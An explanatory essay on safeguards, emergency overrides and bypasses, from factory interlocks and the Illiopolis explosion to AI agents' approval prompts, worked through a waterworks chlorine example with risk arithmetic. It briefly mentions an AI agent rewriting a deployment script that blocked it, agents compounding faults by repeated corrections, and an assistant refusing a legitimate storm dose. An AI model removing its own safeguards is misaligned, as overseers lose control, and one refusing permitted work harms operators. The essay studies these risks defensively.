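In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) writes about software reliability and expects some companies to let AI agents respond first when a system breaks down. He thinks the agents will fix many faults but will one day meet one they can't handle and make it worse by trying. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did. This is a prediction, and he has no case of it yet. At a waterworks, an agent might respond to falling chlorine by repeatedly raising the setpoint when the real cause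 is an empty supply tank. When someone refills the tank, the raised setpoint would cause an overdose of chlorine in the water. Limiting how many corrections the agent may attempt before it calls someone would prevent the worst of this.

### What to leave to the model

The arguments on both sides fit a rule that the model may refuse orders the plant's limits allow, but may not approve orders they forbid. If the model misses a bad order, the plant is still at least as well protected as it would be with an ordinary screen, provided that the model's own commands face the same limits.

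Under this rule, the model can interpret the operator's words, choose which question to ask, draft a plan and point out an unusual value. It should not determine its own permissions, the highest chlorine setting, whether an operator has really said yes, or whether an address belongs to the live plant. Similarly, the survey by Bilal and colleagues describes each level of an agent's autonomy by the tools it may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the gates it cannot bypass. A more careful model might justify adding a tool for making changes, but it is a poor reason to remove a gate.

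Too much caution can also do harm. After a storm the operator may need 2.8 mg/L, and an assistant that has learned to reject high values may refuse. She should be able to enter 2.8 at the plant's own screen, where the limit of 3 still applies, without first having to persuade the assistant.

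## Bypasses and emergency overrides

If a flood washes sewage into the river and the operator needs 3.5 mg/L of chlorine, the controller will block the dose because its limit is 3 mg/L. She has to suspend the limit. An override is an authorised way to do this temporarily, and a bypass is the same thing done without authority. People bypass safeguards every day, not just in rare events such as floods.

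### Why people defeat safeguards

Most people who defeat a safeguard are trying to get a job done. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) lists the most frequent reasons. Some repairs are impossible with the guard in place. Some guards hide the work or are unreliable, and many slow production.

Hospitals have the same problem with barcode scanners. Nurses are supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug before giving a dose. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround with 31 causes, including unreadable wristbands, flat batteries and lost wireless connections. When the scanner rejects the right drug, a nurse has little choice but to bypass the scan.

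Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, tried to measure how common bypassing is for Germany's statutory accident insurers. They collected 940 questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from inspectors and workplace safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of protective devices on machines were defeated, permanently or temporarily. The figure is based on their knowledge of factories rather than a count. When asked for the reasons, respondents cited saving time, working under time pressure or producing more in 43% of their answers.

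Inspectors also examined 202 cases in metalworking companies where they had found a bypassed safety device or staff had pointed one out. Most of the machines were fairly new. The average bypass took 12 minutes to set up, and a worker can quickly save more time than that. If opening a guard adds 30 seconds and the worker has to do it 40 times a shift, bypassing it saves 20 minutes a day.

Workers who had defeated a device for a special task, such as setting up the machine, left it defeated for automatic running in 69% of cases. The workers rated the resulting danger 2.5 on a six-point scale, while the inspectors rated it 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who regularly work on such a machine without getting hurt come to think it is safe. Nearly 60% of the companies tolerated the bypass, and 14% of the operators said that their employer expected it.

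DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, mostly safety specialists, conducted from 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which counted devices rather than machines and came from metalworking. For wood and metal companies, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents nevertheless believed that the problem had declined over the previous ten years.

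People defeated safeguards most often when finding faults, followed by setting up and repair. At small companies, 37.1% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23.1% at large ones, which is a bad sign for small waterworks. Where managers tolerated bypassing, 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% elsewhere. Tolerant managers may be lax in other ways too, so their tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

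### Assessing the incentive

Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on guards, designers work out why anyone would want to defeat an interlock before they finalize the design. The method for this comes from IFA, the German insurers' research institute. *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119* (Görnemann, 2016) explains that designers first take basic precautions, such as fastening the switch properly, and then assess the incentive to defeat the interlock.

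Assessors can judge the incentive to defeat an interlock by filling in a table of every task and operating mode, as shown in Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020). For each task, they note whether the machine's modes permit it and whether a worker can do it without defeating the interlock. They then rate the benefit of defeating it, such as speed, a better view or less effort, as none, minor or substantial. Under the rules in IFA's *A new app* (2018), even a minor benefit counts as an incentive. If a necessary task is impossible without defeating the interlock, the machine is unsafe, whatever the other ratings.

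Designers should try to remove the incentive to bypass a safeguard, for example by adding a slow mode for setting up the machine. They need extra measures against tampering, such as a hidden switch, only if some incentive remains. Removing the incentive comes first because a stronger lock doesn't help the person who still has to clean the machine.

The same table works for the limits at the waterworks:

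| Task | Can she do it with the limits on? | Gain from a bypass | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise chlorine from 1.5 to 1.6 mg/L | Yes | None | No change |
| Raise it to 2.5 after a storm, at 0.2 an hour | Yes, but it takes five hours | Substantial | A storm mode with a faster rate |
| Test the sensor with a 5 mg/L sample | No, the trip stops the pump | Substantial | A test mode that holds a fixed dose for 15 minutes |
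| Disinfect a repaired pipe at 25 mg/L | No | Substantial | A mode that closes the outlet to the town |

The sensor test is the easiest to overlook, because the engineer who designs the trip may never have cleaned a sensor. An operator who has to disable the trip every month to do her job will probably eventually forget to restore it.

### The explosion at Illiopolis

On 23 April 2004, an operator at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, was cleaning a reactor, a pressure vessel used to make PVC from highly flammable vinyl chloride. After washing it from the upper floor, he had to go downstairs and open two valves to drain the water. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007), he most likely turned towards the wrong group of reactors at the bottom of the stairs and went to one that was full and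 running. The reactors stood in similar groups of four, and nothing on the lower floor showed which of them were in use.

The drain valve opened, but the bottom valve did not, because an interlock held it shut while the reactor was under pressure. To a worker who thought the reactor was empty, this would have looked like a fault. He had no radio or intercom to ask the operators upstairs. He attached an air hose that overrode the interlock, a step meant only for emergencies, and vinyl chloride sprayed onto the floor. Alarms sounded, but the supervisor and operators stayed to try to slow the release. The vapour exploded, killing five workers and seriously injuring three.

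The companies had received several warnings. In 1992 a hazard analysis for the previous owner, Borden Chemical, recommended changes to the interlock's bypass, which Borden never made. In 1999 another analysis predicted a massive release if someone opened the valve on a running reactor, but Borden accepted the interlock as sufficient. In 2003 an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, opened the bottom valve of the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride. Formosa decided that Illiopolis needed no changes because its valve controls were different. In February 2004 an operator at Illiopolis bypassed a bottom-valve interlock and caused a significant release. Formosa concluded that the interlock needed more controls, but had not added them when the plant exploded two months later.

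The override had a legitimate use. If cooling and venting failed to control a reactor's pressure, operators had an emergency procedure for transferring its contents, and an interlock that kept the valve shut under pressure could have stopped them. But one person could use the override alone, acting on a mistaken belief. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) identifies reliance on a written procedure as a root cause, and the board suggests that locks could have prevented the misuse. If an operator upstairs had kept the key, the man with the hose would have had to ask for it, and the operator would probably have refused because the pressure readings were also upstairs.

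### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have long disagreed about whether a trained pilot should be able to override a safeguard. The Airbus A320 and its successors have hard limits. Their flight computers normally prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or loading it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing traditionally prefers soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying more force. On the Boeing 777, for example, the control wheel starts to push back when the bank passes about 35 degrees.

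Hard limits have the advantage of letting a frightened pilot act at once. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick fully back, and the computers will make the aircraft climb about as steeply as it can without stalling. With a soft limit, the pilot has only seconds to judge how far to pull. In 2009, an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York and came down in the Hudson River, and everyone survived. US investigators found that its hard limits had let the captain pull fully back without the risk of a stall.

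Supporters of soft limits argue that slight damage to the aircraft is better than hitting the ground. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747, an older design without computers that enforce such limits, fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew pulled out at around 5 times the force of gravity, twice what an Airbus would allow, and landed with a badly damaged tail. Supporters of hard limits can reply that the dive began when the aircraft rolled over while the captain was preoccupied with a failed engine, and that a bank limit might have prevented it.

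A hard limit can also act wrongly when its sensors fail. In October 2008, a faulty data unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down and injured more than 100 people. The pilots had done nothing wrong. In 2014, frozen sensors caused a Lufthansa Airbus A321 to lose about 4,000 feet after leaving Bilbao. European regulators then ordered airlines to give crews an emergency procedure for switching the protection off. Even the hard-limit design therefore needed an override, though only for failures of the safeguard itself.

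### An emergency nobody planned for

Designers of power grids and waterworks know less than airliner designers about the conditions their systems will face. Suppose a flood has washed sewage into the river, and the county health officer wants 3.5 mg/L of chlorine in the water until the sewage clears. The engineer who set the controller's limit at 3 mg/L never considered sewage. Federal rules allow a temporary excess of chlorine for such a problem, and the operator can see the river, which the controller can't. At Fukushima, valves closed, probably as designed, and cut off cooling the reactor badly needed.

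If the plant has no override, she may also resort to something worse, such as running the dosing pump by hand with no limit or asking a mechanic to disconnect the controller. An official override at 3.5 is much safer than an improvised bypass that allows anything.

On the other hand, people perform worst in emergencies, and many of the emergencies they think they see will be misdiagnoses. A low chlorine reading after a flood could mean that sewage is using up the chlorine and the water needs more, or that mud has covered the sensor and it needs cleaning. The operator at Illiopolis and the tanker driver who suspected a faulty probe both had plausible reasons to think the safeguard was wrong. An override also exposes staff to pressure, and judging by the German figures, some managers would order operators to use it.

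Experience may make an operator's judgement worse. Suppose the limits at a site wrongly refuse 18 orders a year and rightly refuse seven. An operator who overrides every refusal will let through all seven bad orders, but she will be right 72% of the time and will remember the 18 times the limit was a nuisance.

Whether a safeguard should have an override depends on whether operators could ever have a good reason to use it. Nobody needs to close a press on a colleague's hand or energise a line that a crew is touching, so the interlocks that prevent these actions should have no override during operation. The right chlorine level depends on conditions that a designer may not have foreseen, so operators should be able to override the chlorine limit. The override should still have a maximum, because an operator responding to a flood can leave out a decimal point.

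### When emergency access becomes routine

Hospitals have used emergency overrides on a large scale. Many electronic record systems restrict staff to their own patients' records but let them open any other record in an emergency if they give a reason. This is called "breaking the glass", after old fire alarms. The argument for it is strong, since knowing an unconscious patient's allergies matters more than enforcing the access restriction.

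Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the logs of a Norwegian hospital system in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff overrode the normal access rules so often and so widely that doing so became routine. They often chose a ready-made reason or typed an uninformative one. The log had too many entries for anyone to realistically check it for misuse. The useful reasons, however, showed which ordinary needs the normal rules did not cover.

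Drug cabinets have a similar override, which lets a nurse take a medicine before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched a cabinet for the sedative Versed by typing its first letters, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She gave it to the patient, who died. She had overlooked several warnings, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She had told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. If so, having to use one would not have prompted her to slow down.

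The remedy in both cases is to make the ordinary route good enough that operators rarely need to bypass it. If nurses need an override to get fluids, the hospital should take fluids off the restricted list. The remaining overrides would then be rare enough for someone to review each one.

### Switching off an AI agent's prompts

Many AI agents ask for approval before they act, and many also have a setting that turns these prompts off. Cursor, a coding tool, once called its version "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". A milder form is standing approval, where the user tells the agent to stop asking about one kind of action.

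Users choose these settings for much the same reasons that machinists defeat guards. A job that takes an agent 30 minutes of work will take an hour and a half if the agent stops 20 times for approval and the user takes an average of three minutes to notice each prompt. Claude Code's users accepted more than nine in ten of its prompts, so most interruptions probably seem like false alarms to them. An overnight job is impossible if the agent has to wait for someone who is asleep.

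By IFA's reasoning, a tool is badly designed if users can finish a necessary job only by switching off every prompt, and scolding them won't help. The agent needs the equivalent of a machine's setting-up mode. It could work without prompts on an isolated copy of the live system, with no login for the live system itself, and a person could review the finished result once. An automatic checker can also replace many of the routine prompts.

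Standing approvals tend to outlast the reason for them, like the guards that stayed open after setting up. They can also cover more than the user intended. An operator who ticks "don't ask again" while raising the chlorine to 1.6 mg/L is thinking of small adjustments, but the approval may cover every future setpoint. A safer approval would record the device, a range of values and an end time, for example changes of up to 0.1 mg/L until the end of the shift. The employer should also be able to lock the "don't ask again" setting on any computer that can connect to the plant.

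Switching off prompts should only ever remove the question. If it also removes the limit, one impatient click has disabled two safeguards.

### What a sound override looks like

An override for the flood might work like this:

| Feature | At the waterworks | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | The operator signs in at the plant under her own name | A shared login that hides who decided |
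| Stated reason | "Sewage in river", with the result of a hand-held chlorine test | A stock phrase that tells the reviewer nothing |
| Narrow scope | The upper limit rises from 3 to 3.5 mg/L, and the trip at 4 stays on | An entry of 35 |
| Automatic expiry | It ends after 12 hours unless she renews it with a new test | A limit that stays wide for months |
| Visible alarm | Every screen shows the override, and a neighbouring utility gets a message | A colleague who assumes the usual limits apply |
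| Later review | An engineer examines it within a week | An exception that becomes a habit |
| No power for the agent | The assistant cannot grant, widen or extend it | An agent that removes an obstacle to finish its task |

The hand-held test is the best way to catch a misdiagnosis, because a muddy sensor and a clean test kit will give different readings. A second person would help too, and the neighbouring utility's operator could confirm the reading by phone, but a flood may cut the lines. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, she should be able to go ahead alone, because a plant that requires two people and has only one effectively has no override. The alarm should record that she acted alone.

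The override could expire at 3 a.m. while sewage is still coming in, so the software should call her an hour beforehand. If she doesn't respond, the setpoint should fall to 3 mg/L, the top of the normal range, rather than to 1.5.

The ban on the agent has to be enforced through permissions, because an agent may rewrite a safeguard that blocks it, as GPT-6 Astra did with a deployment script. The assistant should therefore have no login that can change the override or the files that define it. It can collect the readings and remind the operator when time is running out, but she has to grant the override on a separate screen or with a physical key. Her override should also leave the assistant's own range at 1 to 2 mg/L, because the flood justifies trusting her judgement for a night but not the assistant's.

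Staff should practise using the override on a simulator once a year, so that they aren't afraid to use it and can do so without fumbling. The engineer who reviews each use should ask whether it was justified and why the operator needed it. If the engineer finds the same reason in three reviews in a year, the plant should change the limit or add a proper mode for the task.

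## What the safeguards achieve together

Every safeguard at the waterworks fails some of the time, and the town comes to harm only when all of them fail on the same bad order. Chemical engineers estimate how often that will happen with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They start with the number of times a year that something goes wrong and multiply it by the chance that each safeguard, or layer, fails to stop it:

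harmful events a year = wrong orders a year × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), analysts estimate how often an accident would occur and compare that with a target frequency, as the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's HSE, explains. If the estimate is too high, the plant needs another layer of protection or a better one. According to HSE's *LOPA*, fuel depots like Buncefield have their own guidance on using the method to decide how reliable their overfill protection must be.

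Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an alarm misses one overdose in 10 and an automatic trip misses one in 100. Together they miss one in 1,000 only if the trip still misses just one in 100 of the overdoses that the alarm missed.

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, lists typical failure probabilities for process plants: 0.01 for a control loop, 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, and 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) quotes a rule from IEC 61511 that a designer who claims that an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold must make the whole chain, including the operator's response, meet the standard.

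### How often people send wrong orders

Engineers often estimate human error with HEART, which sorts tasks into nine types with nominal error rates from 0.00002 to 0.55. It puts a skilled, unhurried person's error rate at 0.0004 per task. The highest rate is for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, which fairly describes a clerk directing a plant she doesn't know. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021) reproduce the HEART tables in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*.

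The analyst then adjusts the nominal rate for conditions that make errors more likely. HEART lists 38, each with a maximum multiplier. Unfamiliarity with a rare but important situation can multiply the error rate by up to 17, the lack of any obvious way to reverse an action by up to 8, and inexperience by up to 3. Few conditions apply in full, so the analyst judges what share of each one is present:

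error rate = nominal rate × [(multiplier − 1) × share + 1] × …

with one bracket for each condition. In a crane example from the Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), the nominal rate is 0.003. Extreme time pressure would multiply it by 11, but the analysts judged the pressure to be about half that bad, which gave a factor of 6 and an error rate of 0.018.

Suppose a fairly new operator at the waterworks changes the chlorine dose after an unusual storm. The closest task type, shifting a system to a new state by following a procedure with some checking, also has a nominal error rate of 0.003.

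| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share present | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| No obvious way to reverse the action | 8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The result is 0.003 × 2 × 2.6 × 2.4, or about 0.037. The shares are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. With all three conditions fully present, the formula gives 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

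In *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) found that most methods multiply such factors by convention, but the few papers that examine the question favour adding their effects. If the analyst adds the three increases to the baseline of 1 (1 + 1 + 1.6 + 1.4 = 5) instead of multiplying the factors, the operator's estimated error rate is 0.015 rather than 0.037.

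The figures are also old, as Williams proposed HEART in 1985. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, went through about 25,000 papers and found 180 with usable data on the conditions. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, in some cases only because nothing new contradicted them. They also added distraction, with a multiplier of up to 4, which would apply to an operator who sends orders on her way to another site. Williams was reviewing his own method, and his company helped pay for the work.

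A teaching example from the Energy Institute shows how far off an estimate can be. The institute adapted it from real cases and deliberately included flaws. In the example, railcars move off while a loading arm is still inside. HEART predicts 7.5 such errors a year, with a range from 2.25 to 150, but the site had two in five years.

*Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk* summarises a test that compared estimates from HEART and two similar methods with known error rates. The average precision was 72%, counting an estimate as precise if it came within a factor of ten of the known rate. HEART can therefore distinguish a common error from a rare one, but it can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 300.

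### The chlorine order in numbers

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements from a waterworks. Suppose a site receives 10,000 orders a year and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, like the 15 mg/L that should have been 1.5. *Modeling Impact of Human Errors on the Data Unavailability and Data Loss* (2018) puts most reported error rates in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.01. That range covers errors of every size, and many wrong orders would be harmless, such as 1.6 typed for 1.5, so the low end, one in 1,000, is a plausible guess for the dangerous ones.

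The plant has three layers of safeguards. The third is a hardware limit, separate from the controller, on how much chlorine the dosing pump can deliver.

| Stage | Share of wrong orders that gets through | Wrong orders left each year |
|---|---|---|
| Order sent | | 10 |
| Confirmation step | 50% | 5 |
| Consequence check | 5% | 0.25 |
| Hardware limit on the pump | 1% | 0.0025 |

The result is 0.0025 harmful events a year at a single waterworks, or one in 400 years. A vendor that sells the same system to 500 waterworks should expect one somewhere about every ten months. The figure covers only wrong orders, so equipment failures, such as a pump that sticks at full speed, need a separate calculation.

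The table gives no credit for the AI model's own caution, because an update can change it. A strict analyst would also give no credit for the confirmation step. LOPA requires each layer to be independent of whatever started the incident, and here the operator who gave the mistaken order also confirms it. Without that layer, the estimated frequency is 0.005 events per year, or one every 200 years.

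### Changing one assumption at a time

| What changes | Harmful events a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 400 years |
| Training cuts wrong orders to a third | 0.0008 | 1,200 years |
| The operator has stopped reading prompts and misses 90% | 0.0045 | 220 years |
| The check relies on faulty records and misses 30% | 0.015 | 67 years |
| Someone bypasses the hardware limit a tenth of the time | 0.027 | 37 years |

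In the last row, the limit has no effect 10% of the time and fails 1% of the remaining time, so its chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

Some of these changes may be closer to ordinary practice than the starting figures are. The 5% and 30% for the consequence check are rounded from Rafy's tests on a model power grid. The 50% for confirmation is generous, because most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved the dangerous command. German surveys of machine safeguards suggest that a bypass for a tenth of the time is not extreme.

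Bypassing the hardware limit does the most damage because the limit was the most reliable layer, and its chance of failing rises nearly elevenfold. The confirmation step already missed half the wrong orders, so an operator who approves everything can at most double the harm. A plant manager with limited time should therefore check whether the pump's limit is still in place rather than rewrite the prompt.

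This ranking depends on the starting figures and on how long the bypass lasts. If the operator initially missed only 5% at the confirmation step, habituation that raised this to 90% would multiply the harm by 18 and top the table. A bypass that is in place less than about 5% of the time, or 18 days a year, does less harm than the faulty records.

The effect of training looks modest here, but unusually, it doesn't depend on the state of the other layers. Cutting wrong orders to a third always cuts the harm to a third. This threefold reduction matches HEART's full multiplier for inexperience, so by that method it is about the most that experience alone could achieve. Good training might also persuade people to leave the hardware limit alone, a benefit not counted in the table. Wen argues that process safety needs more emphasis on human reliability, not just on more reliable AI. The bypass row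 gives this some support, since even the hardware layer depends on people not defeating it.

Changing one assumption at a time also doesn't show how quickly several modest failures add up. If the operator misses 90%, the check misses 30% and the limit is out of action 10% of the time, the expected rate is 0.29 harmful events a year, or one every three and a half years. A neglected plant could easily have all three problems.

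### When one cause defeats several layers

All of these results assume that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the plant's data sheet lists the usual chlorine target as 15 mg/L because someone left out a decimal point. The operator copies 15 from the sheet. The prompt compares her order with the "normal" value on the same sheet, so it flags nothing. The consequence check takes its upper limit from the sheet, and so did the contractor who adjusted the pump's hardware limit. All three layers fail together, and we can't estimate how often that will happen by multiplying their separate chances of failing.

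Such a common cause can account for most harmful events even if it is very rare. If it causes one wrong order in 1,000, it adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 harmful events a year, four times as many as all the independent failures combined. The total rises to 0.0125 a year, or one in 80 years. Making the consequence check ten times better would barely help, because the check would still take its limit from the same sheet. Having someone set the pump's limit from the manufacturer's data and a measured dose would help far more.

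Layers can also fail together because they are weak at the same times. The 10.9% in the bypass example is right only if wrong orders are spread evenly over the year. But people bypass limits during repairs and start-ups, when orders are unusual and staff are in a hurry. If the limit is bypassed a tenth of the time and half of the wrong orders arrive then, the limit fails for about 50% of wrong orders, and the plant can expect a harmful event every eight years instead of every 37.

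Adding a second person doesn't guarantee a second independent check. The Energy Institute describes a plant that required two operators to check each chemical before adding it to a batch. The operators thought they were meant to work as a team, so one checked the chemical, the other filled in the form, and both signed. Separately written software has a similar weakness. Xia cites a 1986 experiment in which independently developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

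### Replacing guesses with measurements

Instead of relying on tables from 1985, a utility can generate its own figures from simulators and field records, as the Energy Institute suggests. It should begin by watching how people do the job. In one of the institute's cases, the procedure for draining water from a fuel tank told operators to take a sample to find where the water ended and the fuel began. They all judged this by sight, sound and smell instead, partly because the equipment left no simple way to take a sample. An analyst working from the procedure would have counted sampling as a check even though nobody did it.

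Next, the utility can plant wrong orders in a simulator that isn't connected to the real pump. If the consequence check misses 20 of 400, its failure rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Even when a test finds no failures, the true rate may not be zero. It could be as high as 0.76% after Rafy's 500 attack trials, and 2.1% for the Claude models after the 174 unsafe requests they received in Xia's tests.

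The planted orders should go through all the layers in one run, because separate tests can't show whether the layers fail for the same reason. If the operator misses half and the check misses 5%, about 25 of 1,000 planted orders should get past both if the layers fail independently. If 60 do, the two layers share a weakness. Some trials should also plant errors in the records. In Xia's test grid, one model holds the true state of the network, and the agent and the checks receive only a second version that may be wrong.

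Operators are harder to test than software. An operator who sees a bad order every ten minutes in a test will read every prompt, but at the assumed rate, an operator at this site would see one about every five weeks. A fair test would use many operators and hide a single bad order in a long session of ordinary work for each.

Trials with novices can test the assumed rate of one dangerous error per 1,000 orders. If 20 novices give 50 orders each, they should make about one such error. Five would be strong evidence that the assumed rate is too low for untrained people. The designer also learns which errors novices make, which may be more useful than the rate.

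Once the plant is running, its staff can use the logs to check the designer's assumptions without waiting for an accident. If the starting figures are right, over ten years operators will cancel about 50 dangerous orders at the prompt, the check will block 47 or 48, and two or three will reach the pump's limit. If the check has blocked 30 after two years, instead of the expected nine or ten, people are sending more wrong orders than the designer assumed or cancelling fewer of them at the prompt. A mechanical limit keeps no log, so the plant also needs to record when the pump reaches it.

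Override records show how many hours the limit was officially suspended, but they don't include unauthorised bypasses. Finding those requires inspections on random days. If inspectors find the limit out of action on 5 of 50 visits, the true share of time is probably between 4% and 21%. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject the 1% in the original calculation.

### Objections to the arithmetic

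Many engineers distrust such calculations because a figure like 0.0025 looks like a measurement. After Buncefield, HSE had 15 LOPA studies reviewed, and the Energy Institute reports that human error rates copied from tables without justification were a recurring problem. It also warns that people gradually come to treat an estimate as the plant's true risk, even if those who made it understood that it wasn't. A developer of a rival method told Baweja and colleagues that talking about error probabilities isn't sensible at all, because performance depends so heavily on the situation.

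The chlorine estimate should be published as a range. If the rate of wrong orders and the failure rates of the check and the hardware limit could each be three times higher or lower, the result lies anywhere between one event in 15 years and one in 10,800 years, which is too wide a range to justify telling a town council that its water is safe for 400 years.

The comparisons are more reliable than the total. If a check goes from missing 5% of wrong orders to missing 30%, the harm is six times as large whether people send ten wrong orders a year or 100. HEART's developer told Baweja and colleagues that precise numbers matter less than finding the most influential factors. Managers who refuse to calculate still make these comparisons implicitly, for example when they pay for a training course but leave the pump's limit unchecked.

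Harmful events may also be too rare to prove the estimate wrong. At 0.0025 events a year, a plant has a 95% chance of going 20 years without one. With the faulty records, the chance is still 74%, so 20 years without an event is weak evidence that a plant's records are sound. Near misses are the best available evidence because they are frequent enough to count. They can't reveal a common cause that has not yet occurred, though, so someone still has to trace where each layer gets its data.

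HEART has no task type for a language model, and an update can change how often the assistant misreads an order. If a new version turns one more order in 1,000 into a dangerous command, the plant has 20 wrong orders a year instead of ten, and the expected harm doubles. The vendor's 500 waterworks would probably all install that version in the same month, so the extra errors would start everywhere at about the same time.

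The utility can limit this problem by counting the model only as a source of wrong orders, not as a layer of protection. The figures for a mechanical limit or a fixed range check then remain valid after the update, provided neither uses AI. The plant should include the planted orders in the tests it runs before accepting an update, and should stop relying on the old estimate until it has tested the new version on them.
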